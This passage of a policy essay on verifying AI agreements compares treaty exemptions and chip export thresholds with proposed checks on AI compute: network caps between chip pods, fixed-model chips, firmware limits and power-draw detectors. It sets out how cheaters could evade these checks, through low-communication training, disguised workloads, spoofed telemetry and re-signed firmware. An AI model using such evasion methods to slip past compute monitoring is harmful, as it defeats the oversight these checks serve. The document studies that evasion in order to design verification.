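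The host had at least 36 hours' warning of an inspection, but learned which base the team had chosen only hours before the team arrived. Those few hours might be enough to unbolt the seats from a few vehicles, but not to refit all the vehicles in a regiment.

After the initial reductions, a state had to accept inspections each year of up to 15 per cent of its "objects of verification", mostly brigades, regiments and storage sites. If the other states used the full quota and chose at random every year, a particular unit had a 0.85⁵, or about 44 per cent, chance of going five years without an inspection.

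The definitions also left a gap, because a unit was an object of verification only if it held treaty-limited equipment. A unit with only look-alikes appeared in the annual data, but inspectors had no automatic right to visit it unless it shared a site with a unit they could inspect. They could ask for a "challenge inspection" of the area, but the host could refuse as long as it gave "all reasonable assurance" that the area contained no limited equipment.

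### The bench in the MT-LB

An owner normally had to destroy a troop carrier to take it off the count, either by cutting sections out of the hull, blowing the vehicle up, or dropping a wrecking ball on it until the hull cracked in at least three places. The owner could also convert a limited number for civilian jobs such as firefighting, but only after cutting away part of the armour.

The negotiators made an exception for the MT-LB, a Soviet tracked vehicle. A state could convert it into a listed look-alike, the MT-LB-AT, by removing the left-hand bench for the infantry squad and welding the ammunition racks to the side and floor at six or more points. The state did not have to do this work at an official reduction site, where other states could watch.

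This was a much weaker barrier than a cracked hull, because a workshop could presumably cut six welds and put the bench back in a day or so. The treaty set no limit on how many MT-LBs a state could modify, but the state had to finish within 40 months of the treaty's entry into force. After that, the main safeguards were that the vehicles stayed in the annual data and that an inspector could check for the bench through an open hatch.

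### Disarmed trainers and a hundred helicopters

For aircraft, the negotiators combined inspection with a cap. The Soviet Union and its allies had training versions of combat aircraft that could carry weapons, so these counted as combat aircraft. The Protocol on Aircraft Reclassification let a state exclude aircraft of seven such models from the count by disarming them, including the MiG-21U, MiG-23U and MiG-25U. Each state could exempt up to 550 aircraft, including at most 130 MiG-25Us. States could not add models to the list later.

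To disarm a training aircraft, the owner removed the weapon fittings, the panels for arming and firing weapons, the reconnaissance and electronic warfare systems, and any aiming equipment that the pilot did not also need for flying. It then removed the wiring for all of these, or cut out sections where removal was impractical. At least 42 days before disarming the first aircraft of each model, it sent the other states a diagram of the weapon systems, a list of the parts it would remove, and photographs of each part's position before and after removal.

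The owner also had to certify each aircraft, giving its serial number and announcing the place and date at least 15 days ahead. Any other state could send inspectors, whom the owner could not refuse, and these visits did not count against the normal inspection quota. The inspectors could enter the cockpit, check the serial number, and have panels removed to see where the parts and wires had been.

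Another state had 30 days from the notice of completion to report an ambiguity. If it did, the aircraft stayed in the count until the states resolved it. This gave other states more power over conversions than New START later gave the other party.

Even after certification, the owner had to report the trainers every year, and inspectors who found one at a base could go inside it and have the same panels removed.

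The treaty treated one group of helicopters similarly. It counted all versions of the Soviet Mi-24 as attack helicopters, but made what it called a "unique exception" for the Mi-24R and Mi-24K. The Soviet Union could exclude up to 100 of these from the count if they had equipment for reconnaissance, for spotting targets, or for taking chemical, biological or radiological samples. Any beyond 100 counted as attack helicopters, whatever equipment they had. The exempt helicopters stayed in the annual data, and inspectors could inspect their interiors.

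The cap on exemptions let the other states calculate the largest violation that false exemptions could hide. No state could have more than 5,150 combat aircraft or 1,500 attack helicopters. If the Soviet Union had been at both limits and had secretly rearmed all 550 exempt trainers and all 100 exempt helicopters, it would have exceeded the aircraft limit by about 11 per cent and the helicopter limit by about 7 per cent. That would have been a serious violation, but it would not have suddenly changed the balance between the alliances.

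The treaty set no such cap on look-alikes. The text gives no reason for the difference, but a combat aircraft is worth far more than a troop carrier, and a state that turned a command vehicle back into a troop carrier would lose a command vehicle. This reasoning applies less well to the MT-LB, which was easy to convert back and had little other value for its owner to lose, so a cap would have made sense there too.

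### Ambulances that were not ambulances

Because the Geneva Convention gives ambulances a special status, the negotiators agreed that an armoured ambulance built on a personnel carrier was neither an armoured combat vehicle nor a look-alike. Its owner therefore did not have to list it, photograph its interior or report it each year, and inspectors had no right to have its hatches opened.

The exemption for ambulances was generous, given how close they were to troop carriers. Unlike a command post, which is full of radios and map tables, an ambulance needs room for people, and a compartment that fits stretchers could probably fit a squad. An ambulance could therefore hardly have passed the test for look-alikes.

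The United States later accused Russia of exploiting the exemption. According to Boese's *CFE Compliance Report Issued; Treaty Adaptation Talks Continue*, the US administration told Congress in a June 1998 report that Russia had left more than 180 armoured combat vehicles out of its July 1997 data by marking them as ambulances. That was only 0.6 per cent of the 30,000 that the former Warsaw Pact states were allowed between them, and the report concluded that none of the violations it described were "militarily significant".

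States also misused the look-alike category. The U.S. Department of State's *Compliance with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe* (2011) lists eleven compliance issues with Russia, three of them about classification. One concerned the ambulances. Russia also failed to declare some look-alikes, and it reported some infantry fighting vehicles as look-alikes and later stopped reporting them at all. Armenia apparently failed to declare some look-alikes too.

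The fighting vehicles show why the reporting duty mattered. While Russia listed them as look-alikes, an inspector who found one could ask for the hatch to be opened and see the seats. After Russia stopped listing them, inspectors no longer had a declared number to compare with what they found.

Exemptions based on an owner's plans were even easier to abuse, because an inspector can check whether a vehicle is missing a bench but not whether its owner intends to sell it. Tanks awaiting export did not count toward the limits. According to Boese, Belarus claimed almost 300 such tanks in 1996 and then swapped nearly 150 of them for tanks in its active units, which raised doubts about whether it had ever meant to sell them. Ukraine's holdings in this category rose from zero in 1992 to more than 700 items in 1997, although the American report found no sign that Ukraine was using them as a reserve.

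These are all American findings about other states, and they involve fairly small numbers. The same report described a much larger gap, of about 2,100 items, between the cuts the Soviet Union would have had to make and those its successor states had accepted. Still, the disputes suggest that an exemption is safer when the exempt items stay in the declarations and inspectors can check the feature that earned the exemption. Negotiators of an AI agreement might be tempted to leave hospitals' computers out of the reporting altogether, for much the same humane reasons that the CFE negotiators had for leaving out ambulances. A state could then hide a training cluster by claiming that it belonged to a hospital.

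### Russia's suspension and withdrawal

Larger disputes ended most work under the treaty. In July 2007 Russia gave notice that it would suspend its obligations, and from 12 December it sent no annual data and refused all inspections. The United States replied that the treaty contained no right to suspend and that Russia's reasons did not justify suspension under international law. According to the U.S. Department of State, Russia said it did not expect to exceed the treaty's limits.

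Satellites were a particularly poor substitute for on-site inspection of look-alikes, because a photograph of parked BTR-60s might not show how many of them counted toward the treaty's limits.

Russia gave notice of full withdrawal on 9 June 2023, more than a year after it invaded Ukraine, and left on 7 November. NATO members began suspending the treaty in response. Verdragenbank's *Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe*, the Dutch government's official record, includes their reasons. Germany argued that without Russia the obligations had become largely one-sided, and France said it was suspending the treaty rather than withdrawing, so that the parties might one day resume it. Belarus suspended it entirely in June 2024.

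The treaty has never formally ended, and 29 states are still parties to it. The Dutch record shows no declaration of suspension from Armenia, Azerbaijan or Ukraine.

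## Chip export limits as a rule about types

No treaty sorts AI chips into limited and permitted types, but the United States has done so on its own since October 2022. A company needs a licence to export a chip to China if the chip's design exceeds certain performance thresholds. American officials don't have to know what a chip will compute, just as nobody had to know which missile was in a silo at Derazhnya.

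### A rule that only one side made

The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) called the control "unilateral" when introducing it and said that it would switch to a multilateral version if an international export control group adopted one. China has not agreed to the control and does not declare its chips or admit inspectors under it. The thresholds also do not limit chips that China designs and makes at home.

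The incentives also differ from those in a treaty. Under START, a country that wanted a bomber to count for less had to satisfy a rival with the opposite interest. In the chip trade, the American seller and the Chinese buyer both want a powerful chip to fall below the threshold, and only the US government wants to stop them.

The United States can revise its chip export rule without negotiating. It closed the first large gap in a year, whereas the SALT II talks took more than six years. It can loosen the rule just as easily, and did in 2026.

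### How to score a chip

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) contains the current formulas. The main one is total processing performance, which is the number of operations a chip can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100, a data centre chip from 2020, can do 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers:

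312 × 16 = 4,992

Many chips can also work on shorter numbers, and do so faster, and the rule counts a chip's highest score across these lengths. The formula uses the chip's theoretical peak, which the bureau assumes is the highest figure the manufacturer claims in a manual or brochure. The rule thus depends on a figure that the seller has good reason to publish, whereas SALT II's type rule depended on a flight test that the other side had to observe.

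Performance density is the score divided by the area of the chip's advanced logic silicon in square millimetres. The A100 has 826 square millimetres, so its density is 4,992 ÷ 826, or about 6.0. Chip-to-chip bandwidth is how much data a chip can exchange with other chips each second, counting both directions.

The table applies these measures to Nvidia's published specifications, with rounding. The two RTX models are gaming cards, which have no dedicated link to other chips.

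| Chip | Total processing performance | Performance density | Chip-to-chip bandwidth (GB/s) | Memory bandwidth (GB/s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 600 | 2,000 |
| A800 | 4,992 | 6.0 | 400 | 2,000 |
| H100 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 3,350 |
| H800 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 400 | 3,350 |
| H20 | 2,368 | 2.9 | 900 | 4,000 |
| RTX 4090 | 5,285 | 8.7 | none | 1,000 |
| RTX 4090D | 4,708 | 7.7 | none | 1,000 |
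| H200 | 15,800 | 19.4 | 900 | 4,800 |

### Designing below the threshold

The 2022 rule covered only chips with both a performance score of at least 4,800 and a chip-to-chip bandwidth of at least 600 gigabytes a second. The A100 met both conditions, so Nvidia could make a version that the rule didn't cover by reducing either figure.

Nvidia reduced the bandwidth between chips. Within weeks, Chinese server makers were advertising the A800, which did the same arithmetic as the A100 but had a bandwidth of 400 gigabytes per second. Lee (2022), in *Exclusive-Nvidia offers new advanced chip for China that meets U.S. export controls*, quoted an analyst who called it "a repackaged A100" but thought the slower links were a clear downgrade for a data centre with thousands of chips working together. Nvidia later made the same change to the H100 and sold the result in China as the H800.

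This was lawful, as the rule specified which chips needed a licence, and Nvidia told Lee that the A800 met the government's "clear test". A clear threshold helps honest companies because they can invest in a design without first asking an official whether they may sell it. But they also know exactly how much performance they can keep.

A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (2023) reported that some chips outside the rule were "nearly comparable" in their ability to train AI models. It dropped the bandwidth condition, so any data centre chip that scored 4,800 or more now needed a licence. According to Fortune (2023), the new rule covered the A800 and H800 as well as the A100 and H100, and the government told Nvidia that the rule applied immediately instead of after the planned 30 days.

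The bureau added performance density to stop buyers from replacing one large chip with several small ones. Suppose a designer splits a chip that scores 6,000 on 800 square millimetres into three equal parts. Each part scores only 2,000, but its density is still 7.5 because its area has also fallen by two thirds. The rule covers any data centre chip that scores at least 1,600 with a density of at least 5.92, so all three parts need a licence. If the designer splits the chip into four, each part scores 1,500, which is below the threshold, but the buyer has to connect more chips.

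A second tier covered weaker chips that "a sufficiently well-resourced actor" could still use to train large systems. It began at a score of 2,400 with a density of 1.6, or a score of 1,600 with a density of 3.2. Companies could export these chips to China if they notified the bureau and it did not object within 25 days.

Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, scored 2,368 with a density of 2.9, just below both thresholds of the second tier. It had 85 per cent less computing performance than the H100, but its memory was faster and it kept the full chip-to-chip bandwidth, which the rule no longer measured. A chip must read a model's weights repeatedly as it produces text, so the faster memory made the H20 better than the H100 for some inference work.

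The RTX 4090D qualified under a different part of the rule, which exempted chips "not designed or marketed" for data centres if they scored less than 4,800. The RTX 4090 scored too high, so Nvidia disabled some of its processing units for China. The resulting card has a density of 7.7 and would have needed a licence if Nvidia had marketed it for data centres. Like the CFE Treaty's exemption for ambulances, this one depends partly on what the owner says the item is for, but the cap of 4,800 limits how powerful a mislabelled chip can be.

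Each time, Nvidia reduced the property that the rule measured and preserved as much of the others as it could. An AI agreement that focused on one property would probably produce the same result, and its parties would need each other's consent to close the gap.

### What a Chinese company trained on permitted chips

The best-known model trained on these chips is DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024. DeepSeek reported training it on 2,048 H800s for about two months. The model was competitive with leading American models of the time, and DeepSeek then built its reasoning model R1 on it.

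The reported figures are plausible. DeepSeek-V3 uses 37 billion of its weights for each token, and DeepSeek trained it on 14.8 trillion tokens. By the usual rule of thumb, this takes about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations (6 × 3.7 × 10¹⁰ × 1.48 × 10¹³). DeepSeek reported 2.66 million chip-hours for this main phase, so each chip would have averaged about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, which is well within what an H800 can do. American officials have alleged that DeepSeek also obtained banned H100s, but it would not have needed them for this run.

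To work around the slower links, DeepSeek's engineers wrote software that kept the chips calculating while data moved between them, and designed the model so that each token needed data from only a few servers. The bandwidth limit made more work for them, but it did not stop them from training a strong model.

The H20 would have been a greater obstacle. An H800 does about 6.7 times as much arithmetic per second as an H20, so the same run would have needed about 13,700 H20s to finish in the same time, assuming they worked equally efficiently. A large company or a state could afford that many, so a threshold for each chip makes a training run more expensive but doesn't limit its size.

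### From the H20 to the H200

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 in China, even though the chip was below the published thresholds. It reversed this in July, and in August Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 per cent of its revenue from these sales.

President Trump went much further on 8 December 2025 when, according to JD Supra, he announced that Nvidia and its competitor AMD could sell China the H200 and the comparable MI325X in exchange for a 25 per cent fee. The H200 scores nearly seven times as high as the H20. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, said that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem".

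China was slow to buy H200s. Kessler told Congress in July 2026 that very few had arrived (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*). The first deliveries to ByteDance and Tencent came in August, under import licences that China issued case by case. Each company had to keep most of its American allowance outside mainland China (James, 2026, *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses*).

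Nvidia had stopped shipping these chips to China by November, after selling $2.4 billion worth in the third quarter, according to Bloomberg's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026). EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes licences that the bureau granted between December 2025 and May 2026. They covered more than 400 times as many chips as DeepSeek had used, but were marked "Approved, not shipped" in the records. American licences were a poor guide to how many chips China had, so an agreement would also need declarations from the buyer.

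### The rule in December 2026

The 2023 thresholds still determine which chips need a licence. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), the law firm Morrison Foerster's account of the latest changes, lists no change to these thresholds.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) sets a second group of thresholds for applications to export chips to China. The bureau considers an application case by case if the chip scores below 21,000 and has a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. It presumes it will refuse applications for more powerful chips. AMD's MI325X scores about 20,900, so the government seems to have set the limits to include chips it had already decided to allow. Nvidia's newer B200 scores about 36,000, well above the threshold.

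The exporter also has to meet conditions that resemble parts of a treaty:

- The total processing performance it sends to China in chips of a given model may not exceed half of what it has shipped to American customers in the same model.
- Before each shipment, an independent American laboratory tests a sample of its own choosing to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than declared.
- The exporter must list any remote users in China and certain other countries, and certify that no military user will have access.

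The laboratory test is a good check on a chip's type, and like the X-ray at Votkinsk, it takes place at a point the goods have to pass through. But it provides no evidence about what the buyer computes afterwards. The United States relies largely on the buyer's promises for that.

A foundry, which makes chips to other companies' designs, must presume that an advanced logic chip is a controlled data centre chip unless it can show otherwise, for example with a statement from an approved designer or a count of fewer than 30 billion transistors. This presumption resembles START's default for cruise missiles, and it prevents a designer from passing off a powerful chip as an ordinary one simply by saying so. In November 2026 the bureau reduced the number of ways to overcome the presumption.

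The larger change in November concerned rented chips. A commenter on the 2022 rule had pointed out that Chinese firms could use chips in other countries over the internet, and the Bureau of Industry and Security agreed in 2023 that this was a problem. In response, the bureau's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires exporters to get a licence to supply advanced chips to any data centre worldwide that they know will provide "significant" computing power to companies based in China. Morrison Foerster gives the threshold as a combined score of 12 million, counted across linked data centres.

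The threshold is equivalent to about 760 H100s. At DeepSeek's efficiency, that many chips could repeat the main phase of DeepSeek-V3's training in just under five months. By late 2026 such a model was far behind the best, so the threshold allows modest training runs but not competitive ones. Because it limits combined performance, buyers cannot avoid it by using more, weaker controlled chips, as they could under the earlier rules.

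The bureau exempted "commercial recommender systems", such as those that choose which videos or products to show people. But a chip that ranks videos can also train a language model. After four years of sorting chips by type, US officials now face the same problem as the inspector in the hall of ten thousand chips, because they can apply this exemption only if they know what the chips are doing.

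### Chips built for inference

An agreement would be easier to verify if permitted work and training used different chips. Under the best test, which comes from the bomber rules, a difference is good evidence if it affects what the item can do and the owner can't easily reverse it.

A designer can make a chip good at inference but poor at training by giving it low numerical precision, little memory or slow links to other chips. Google's first AI chip, which it began using in 2015, worked on 8-bit whole numbers and was meant only for inference. Training at the time required higher precision, so the chip was unsuited to it.

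Chip type has since become a less reliable sign of whether a chip is used for training or inference. DeepSeek did much of DeepSeek-V3's training in an 8-bit format. An owner with good programmers may also be able to train on an inference chip by splitting the work differently or accepting a slower run. The owner does not have to alter the hardware, so an inspector would find every chip as declared.

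The H20 is close to being an inference-only chip. It is slow at training for its price, and software can't add the arithmetic units it lacks. But enough H20s could still train a large model, so an agreement could count them at a discount, as START did with bombers, but shouldn't exempt them.

### Chips that run only one model

A stronger method is to build a model's weights into the chip. An ordinary chip reads the weights from memory, which the owner can overwrite. In a fixed-model chip, the circuit pattern represents the weights, so nobody can change them after manufacture. In early 2026, the Canadian start-up Taalas announced one that runs Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta.

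This difference limits what the chip can do and is very hard to reverse. A chip that cannot change its weights cannot train the model it contains. To switch to a different model, the owner would have to order new chips from a factory, which takes months and leaves a trail in the supply chain.

Inspectors would still need to confirm that a chip had no general-purpose processor hidden beside the fixed circuits. Comparing its outputs with the declared model's would not reveal unused circuits, so inspectors would probably also have to take apart a few randomly chosen chips. Designers might also leave some flexibility on purpose. Taalas, for example, included memory for small add-on sets of weights that adjust the model's behaviour, and someone could train these on other hardware.

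The main drawback is cost. Llama 3.1 8B has 8 billion weights, so at the same density a model with a trillion weights would need about 125 chips. When a better model came out, or someone found a dangerous flaw in the old one, the owner would have to replace all the chips. A hospital that used one stable model for years might accept this, but a company that updates its chatbot every few months would not.

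Fixed-model chips could still contribute to training elsewhere, because they can produce large amounts of text cheaply and a developer could train a new model to imitate that text. An agreement that used these chips to protect ordinary services would therefore have to limit the general-purpose chips used for that training.

### Limits set in firmware

Firmware is the built-in software that controls a chip. A firmware limit is cheap because the manufacturer can use one chip design for every market and restrict only some of the chips. The limit can also affect function directly, for instance by slowing the chip down when the firmware detects a training run.

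Nvidia tried something similar in 2021, when people mining the cryptocurrency Ethereum were buying up its gaming cards. It released cards that detected mining calculations and ran them at about half speed, while games ran normally. Nvidia said users could not remove the limiter because the card, its firmware and the driver software checked one another.

The limiter began to fail within weeks, when Nvidia accidentally released a driver that disabled it on one graphics card model. Independent programmers then found ways to recover part of the lost speed, and by May 2022 they had recovered essentially all of it. They did this for the modest profits of mining at home, whereas a state that wanted to train a banned AI model would have far more money and better engineers.

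Training would also be harder for a limiter to detect than Ethereum mining was. Mining was one fixed calculation that looked nothing like a game, whereas training looks much like inference. An overly sensitive limiter would slow down the services that the agreement was supposed to protect.

Factory settings can be more durable. Nvidia said that the A800 "cannot be programmed to exceed" the 2022 threshold, and HotHardware guessed in *NVIDIA's A800 Data Center GPU Sidesteps US Ban On Chip Exports* that the chip used a lock like the mining limiter. No one seems to have publicly reported restoring the missing bandwidth. Manufacturers can make such a limit permanent by blowing tiny fuses in the silicon, which software cannot repair.

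The 2022 rule covered chips that "have or are programmable to have" the bandwidth it restricted, so a setting that the buyer could reverse would not have exempted the A800. An AI agreement could use the same wording and count a blown fuse as a conversion, but not an ordinary firmware setting.

Manufacturers can also design a chip to accept only firmware that carries their digital signature. This works reasonably well against a buyer abroad, who would need to steal the signing key or find a flaw in the chip. It is much weaker when the manufacturer is in the country under inspection, because the government there could order the company to sign new firmware without the limit.

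## Network limits that allow inference but not training

An agreement could restrict the network between chips instead of relying on firmware limits, which have to hold against an owner who has the chip and plenty of time to attack it. Training a large model in the usual way requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data every few seconds, while chips that answer customers' questions exchange very little. If each group of chips had only a slow connection to the rest, hospitals and banks could keep their AI services, but a large training run would take impractically long.

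### Why training needs so much traffic

A large model doesn't fit on one chip, so operators divide each copy among a group of chips, often called a pod. The chips within a pod need fast links for both training and inference, because every token has to pass through weights on many of them. Training and inference differ in their traffic between pods, so a network limit can target that traffic.

In a conventional training run, each pod has its own copy of the model and works on different text. At each step it computes a gradient, a list of numbers showing how each weight should change. The pods average their gradients and apply the result, which keeps the copies identical. Since the gradient has one number for every weight, each pod has to send and receive roughly a model's worth of data at every step.

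During inference, a pod receives a question and returns an answer. It doesn't need to average anything with neighbouring pods, and it would work just as well if they were switched off.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin (2026), in *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification*, estimated the difference for DeepSeek-R1, which has 671 billion weights. At two bytes per weight, its gradient takes up about 1.3 terabytes:

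671 × 10⁹ × 2 = 1.34 × 10¹² bytes

If a step takes ten seconds and a pod both sends and receives that much, the traffic is about 2.7 × 10¹¹ bytes a second, which they round to 10¹¹. For inference, they took a pod of 72 chips, each handling 10,000 tokens a second at two bytes a token:

72 × 10,000 × 2 = 1.44 × 10⁶ bytes a second

On these figures, training needs around 100,000 times as much traffic as inference. The estimates are rough, but a limit would still fit easily between them if either were wrong by a factor of ten.

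### From the Fixed Set to a draft treaty

The idea grew out of American export rules. In January 2024, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues at RAND, an American research institute, were looking for technical features that could qualify a chip for an exemption from them. Sarbakysh and Moskvin recount that one proposal was the "Fixed Set", a small group of chips that had fast links to one another but that the owner could not easily connect to other chips.

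Manufacturers would have to build this into new hardware. Later that year, in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Aaron Scher and Lisa Thiergart of MIRI estimated that it would take three to five years. They thought operators could do something similar within one or two years by keeping existing chips and slowing the network between pods. Inspectors could check the connections and use cameras to monitor for changes.

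One proposed limit for a pod of 128 H100s is 1 megabit, or 125 kilobytes, a second. It is based on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with 405 billion weights. Training that model conventionally would take 131 gigabytes a second in each direction for every pod, while a pod that only handled text for customers would need about 85 kilobytes a second. A 5G phone is about 500 times faster than the limit, and a hidden radio link of that speed might be enough for a training run. The proposal therefore includes putting each pod in a metal cage that blocks radio signals.

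A slow connection is a functional difference by the standard of the bomber rules, because it restricts what the pod can do. But it is much easier to reverse than most conversions in the nuclear treaties. Reopening a Trident tube takes the United States months, while speeding up a slow network requires only faster switches and cables. Scher and Thiergart saw some advantage in this, since the parties could quickly restore the network if large training runs became safe. But a state that decided to break the agreement could restore it just as quickly, so occasional inspections would not be enough.

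Later work on the chip-based version includes *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), which proposes hardware that could limit how many AI chips an owner connects.

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) proposed a draft treaty that includes network limits. The United States and China would lead a ban on training runs above 10²⁴ operations, while people could keep using existing models. Article VII would let the agreement's technical body restrict "the bandwidth and latency between different chips" (latency is the delay before data arrives) to separate permitted inference from prohibited training. The article sets no figure and lists several other methods, including resident inspectors, cameras and power sensors. The burden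 of proof is on the owner, as it was for conventional cruise missiles under START, so the owner has to switch off a site's chips if the technical body cannot get enough assurance about what they are doing.

### A test with four chips

Sarbakysh and Moskvin published a working prototype in July 2026, in a project that Scher supervised. They used two servers on Microsoft's Azure cloud, each with two A100 chips, and joined them with a 100-gigabit Ethernet link. A small program on each server measured the data going in and out and reported the amount every 15 seconds.

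For the prohibited work, the researchers trained two language models across all four chips: Llama 3.1 with 8 billion weights, and a 3.7-billion-weight version of Mixtral, which uses only some of its weights for each token. Both runs continued training an existing model but produced the same kind of traffic as training from scratch.

The permitted work in the experiments consisted of running one model that answered questions in text, one that generated images and one that made five-second videos. The experiments also included an attempt to get around the limit with a training method that rarely exchanges data.

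| Work | Traffic between the two servers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training, either model | 2 to 3 GB/s |
| Training with rare exchanges | Mostly none, with bursts of 150 to 200 MB/s |
| Generating images | Peaks near 700 kB/s |
| Generating short videos | Below 1 MB/s, with long gaps between bursts |
| Generating text | About 10 kB/s |

Ordinary training produced at least 200,000 times as much traffic as text inference, which fits the theory well. Sarbakysh and Moskvin proposed a limit of 1 megabyte per second, which they chose largely by looking at the graphs.

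This limit leaves little room for some honest users. Image generation came within 30 per cent of it at only one request every two seconds, so a busier service might exceed it. The 72-chip pod in the proposers' DeepSeek-R1 estimate would need 1.4 megabytes a second for text alone. They recommend tailoring the limit to each site's services and letting operators negotiate a higher one if they can show that their inference needs more traffic. Negotiators would then have to agree on a limit for each kind of service, and operators would have a reason to exaggerate their needs.

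Loading a model is a more basic difficulty. A pod has to receive the model's weights before it can run inference, and in the test this exceeded the limit every time. Under Scher and Thiergart's stricter limit, loading Llama 3.1 405B would take about 75 days. They suggested letting each pod use a fast connection occasionally, perhaps once every 48 hours.

Sarbakysh and Moskvin suggest a safer arrangement, in which the operator puts the weights on a server that the verifier trusts. The server checks that the file is a permitted model and then passes it to the pod. A one-way gate would be useful here, because loading only moves data into the pod, whereas pods that train together must both send and receive.

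The test was very small. Companies often spread one large model over dozens of chips in many servers, but here the text model fitted on a single server, so the two servers had little data to exchange. The test did not include reinforcement learning, the many small experiments that developers run, or other uses of AI chips such as weather simulation. The monitoring program also ran on the operator's own machines and did not cover every network connection. Sarbakysh and Moskvin call this version "trivially spoofable". The test provides good evidence that the two kinds of work produce different traffic, but little evidence about whether inspectors could catch a state trying to hide the difference.

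A firm called Amodo was building a limiter that runs on separate network processors, according to Sarbakysh and Moskvin. The limiter would depend less on the operator's software, but inspectors would still have to make sure that no data bypassed it.

### Training that needs less traffic

The method used to try to evade the limit was DiLoCo, short for "distributed low-communication" training. Each pod trains its own copy of the model for many steps before the pods combine their results. Researchers developed such methods to train models on computers in different places. In published experiments, the resulting models were nearly as good as conventionally trained ones, but they were far smaller than the leading models.

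In the July test, the servers exchanged data every 500 steps, which reduced total traffic from more than 10 terabytes to about 100 gigabytes. The monitoring program still raised an alarm because each burst far exceeded anything inference produced.

If nobody had responded to the alarm, only the limit itself would have hindered training. At 1 megabyte a second, the ordinary run would have needed almost four months to move its data, instead of about an hour and a half. The low-communication run would have needed about 28 hours. If that run would otherwise have taken about as long as the ordinary one, the limit would have slowed it roughly twentyfold, which a patient state might well accept.

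Scher and Thiergart had allowed for this. They assumed that a cheater could exchange data 100 times less often and compress it 100-fold, which would reduce the 131 gigabytes a second for Llama to about 13 megabytes a second. They then set their limit about 100 times lower than that. Both factors of 100 are rough estimates from published experiments, and Scher and Thiergart call the adjustment a large source of error. The adjustment also does not cover better methods that researchers might develop later.

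Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design from a company that works on verification, would allow far more traffic.

| Proposal | Chips in a group | Limit per group | Limit per chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and Thiergart | 128 | 125 kB/s | 1 kB/s |
| Sarbakysh and Moskvin | 2 | 1 MB/s | 500 kB/s |
| Lucid Computing | 72 | 125 MB/s | 1.7 MB/s |

Lucid Computing chose a high network limit so that honest operators would hardly notice it, even if their customers sent many images. Its design relies heavily on limiting memory, so each pod would have just enough to run the largest permitted model. Training takes several times as much memory per weight as inference, so a cheater who wanted to train a model ten times larger would have to spread each copy over at least 16 pods, and probably 36 or more. These pods would have to exchange data constantly over slow links.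 A router would also send each request to a random pod, so that pods could not easily pass work to chosen partners.

The company estimates that such a training run would need at least 350 times as many chips, or 350 times as long. An AI model generated the appendix that gives this figure, and the company has not built the system yet. The design also protects much less against new models of the same size as the permitted ones, because models of that size fit in a pod. This gap is serious because developers keep finding ways to get more capability from a model of a given size.

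Low-communication training has already led MIRI to change the draft agreement, which originally required states to register any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) explains that a cheater might link thousands of smaller, unregistered clusters over the internet. In April 2026 MIRI therefore added a second threshold, which would also require states to register any cluster with more than 1,280 gigabytes of chip memory, the amount in 16 H100s. MIRI estimates that this nearly doubles the cost of such a scheme and makes the cheater use five times as many sites, each of which somebody might notice or report.

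The draft would also restrict research into decentralised training that could help people evade monitoring. SALT II's definition of MIRVs covered steering devices that nobody had invented yet. This draft would go further by trying to stop people from developing new training methods that evade monitoring. The restriction seems hard to enforce, since much of the research is public and has legitimate uses, but without it the network limit might need frequent tightening.

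### Recognising training by its power draw

Inspectors could also leave the network at full speed and try to recognise training from physical signs. In *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, Rahman and Tajdari (2026) collected nine readings that Nvidia chips already report, including power, temperature and memory use, over 1,404 runs on nine kinds of chip. Their program used these readings to distinguish training from other work with 98.2 per cent accuracy.

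They then spent five rounds disguising training and improving the program. In tests with new disguises, it caught at least 99.6 per cent of multi-chip training. It did worst on single-chip training by an opponent who had studied how the program worked, catching as little as 43 per cent.

False alarms could be a bigger problem than the reported accuracy suggests. The program mistook about 3 per cent of other work for training, so in a hall of 10,000 chips, none of them training, it might flag 300 at any given time. The owner's software could also report false readings. Rahman and Tajdari say their results hold only if tamper-resistant hardware protects the readings on their way to the verifier.

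Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped their own sensor around the power cables of an H200 so that they did not have to rely on the owner's software. From five-second recordings, their program distinguished training, inference and non-AI work with 97 per cent accuracy, even for models that were new to it. They also tested four ways of disguising training. The program at first detected one of these only 48 to 88 per cent of the time. The weight update was especially recognisable, and adding a rule to detect it raised the rate to at least 98 per cent. The disguises also slowed training by 28 to 69 per cent.

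In both studies, the verifier had to anticipate what disguised training might look like. In November, Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, instead recorded the current that an H200 drew during permitted work and had a program flag anything that looked different. The program flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the training recordings, including those of training disguised in five ways. When Kimpson hid 188 short bursts of training among inference, it caught them all, typically within three seconds.

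The program raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours. That rate is excellent for one chip, but it would mean more than 1,100 false alarms an hour across ten thousand chips. Inspectors would have to combine the signals from many chips before investigating. Kimpson also used a tiny model, with 168 million weights.

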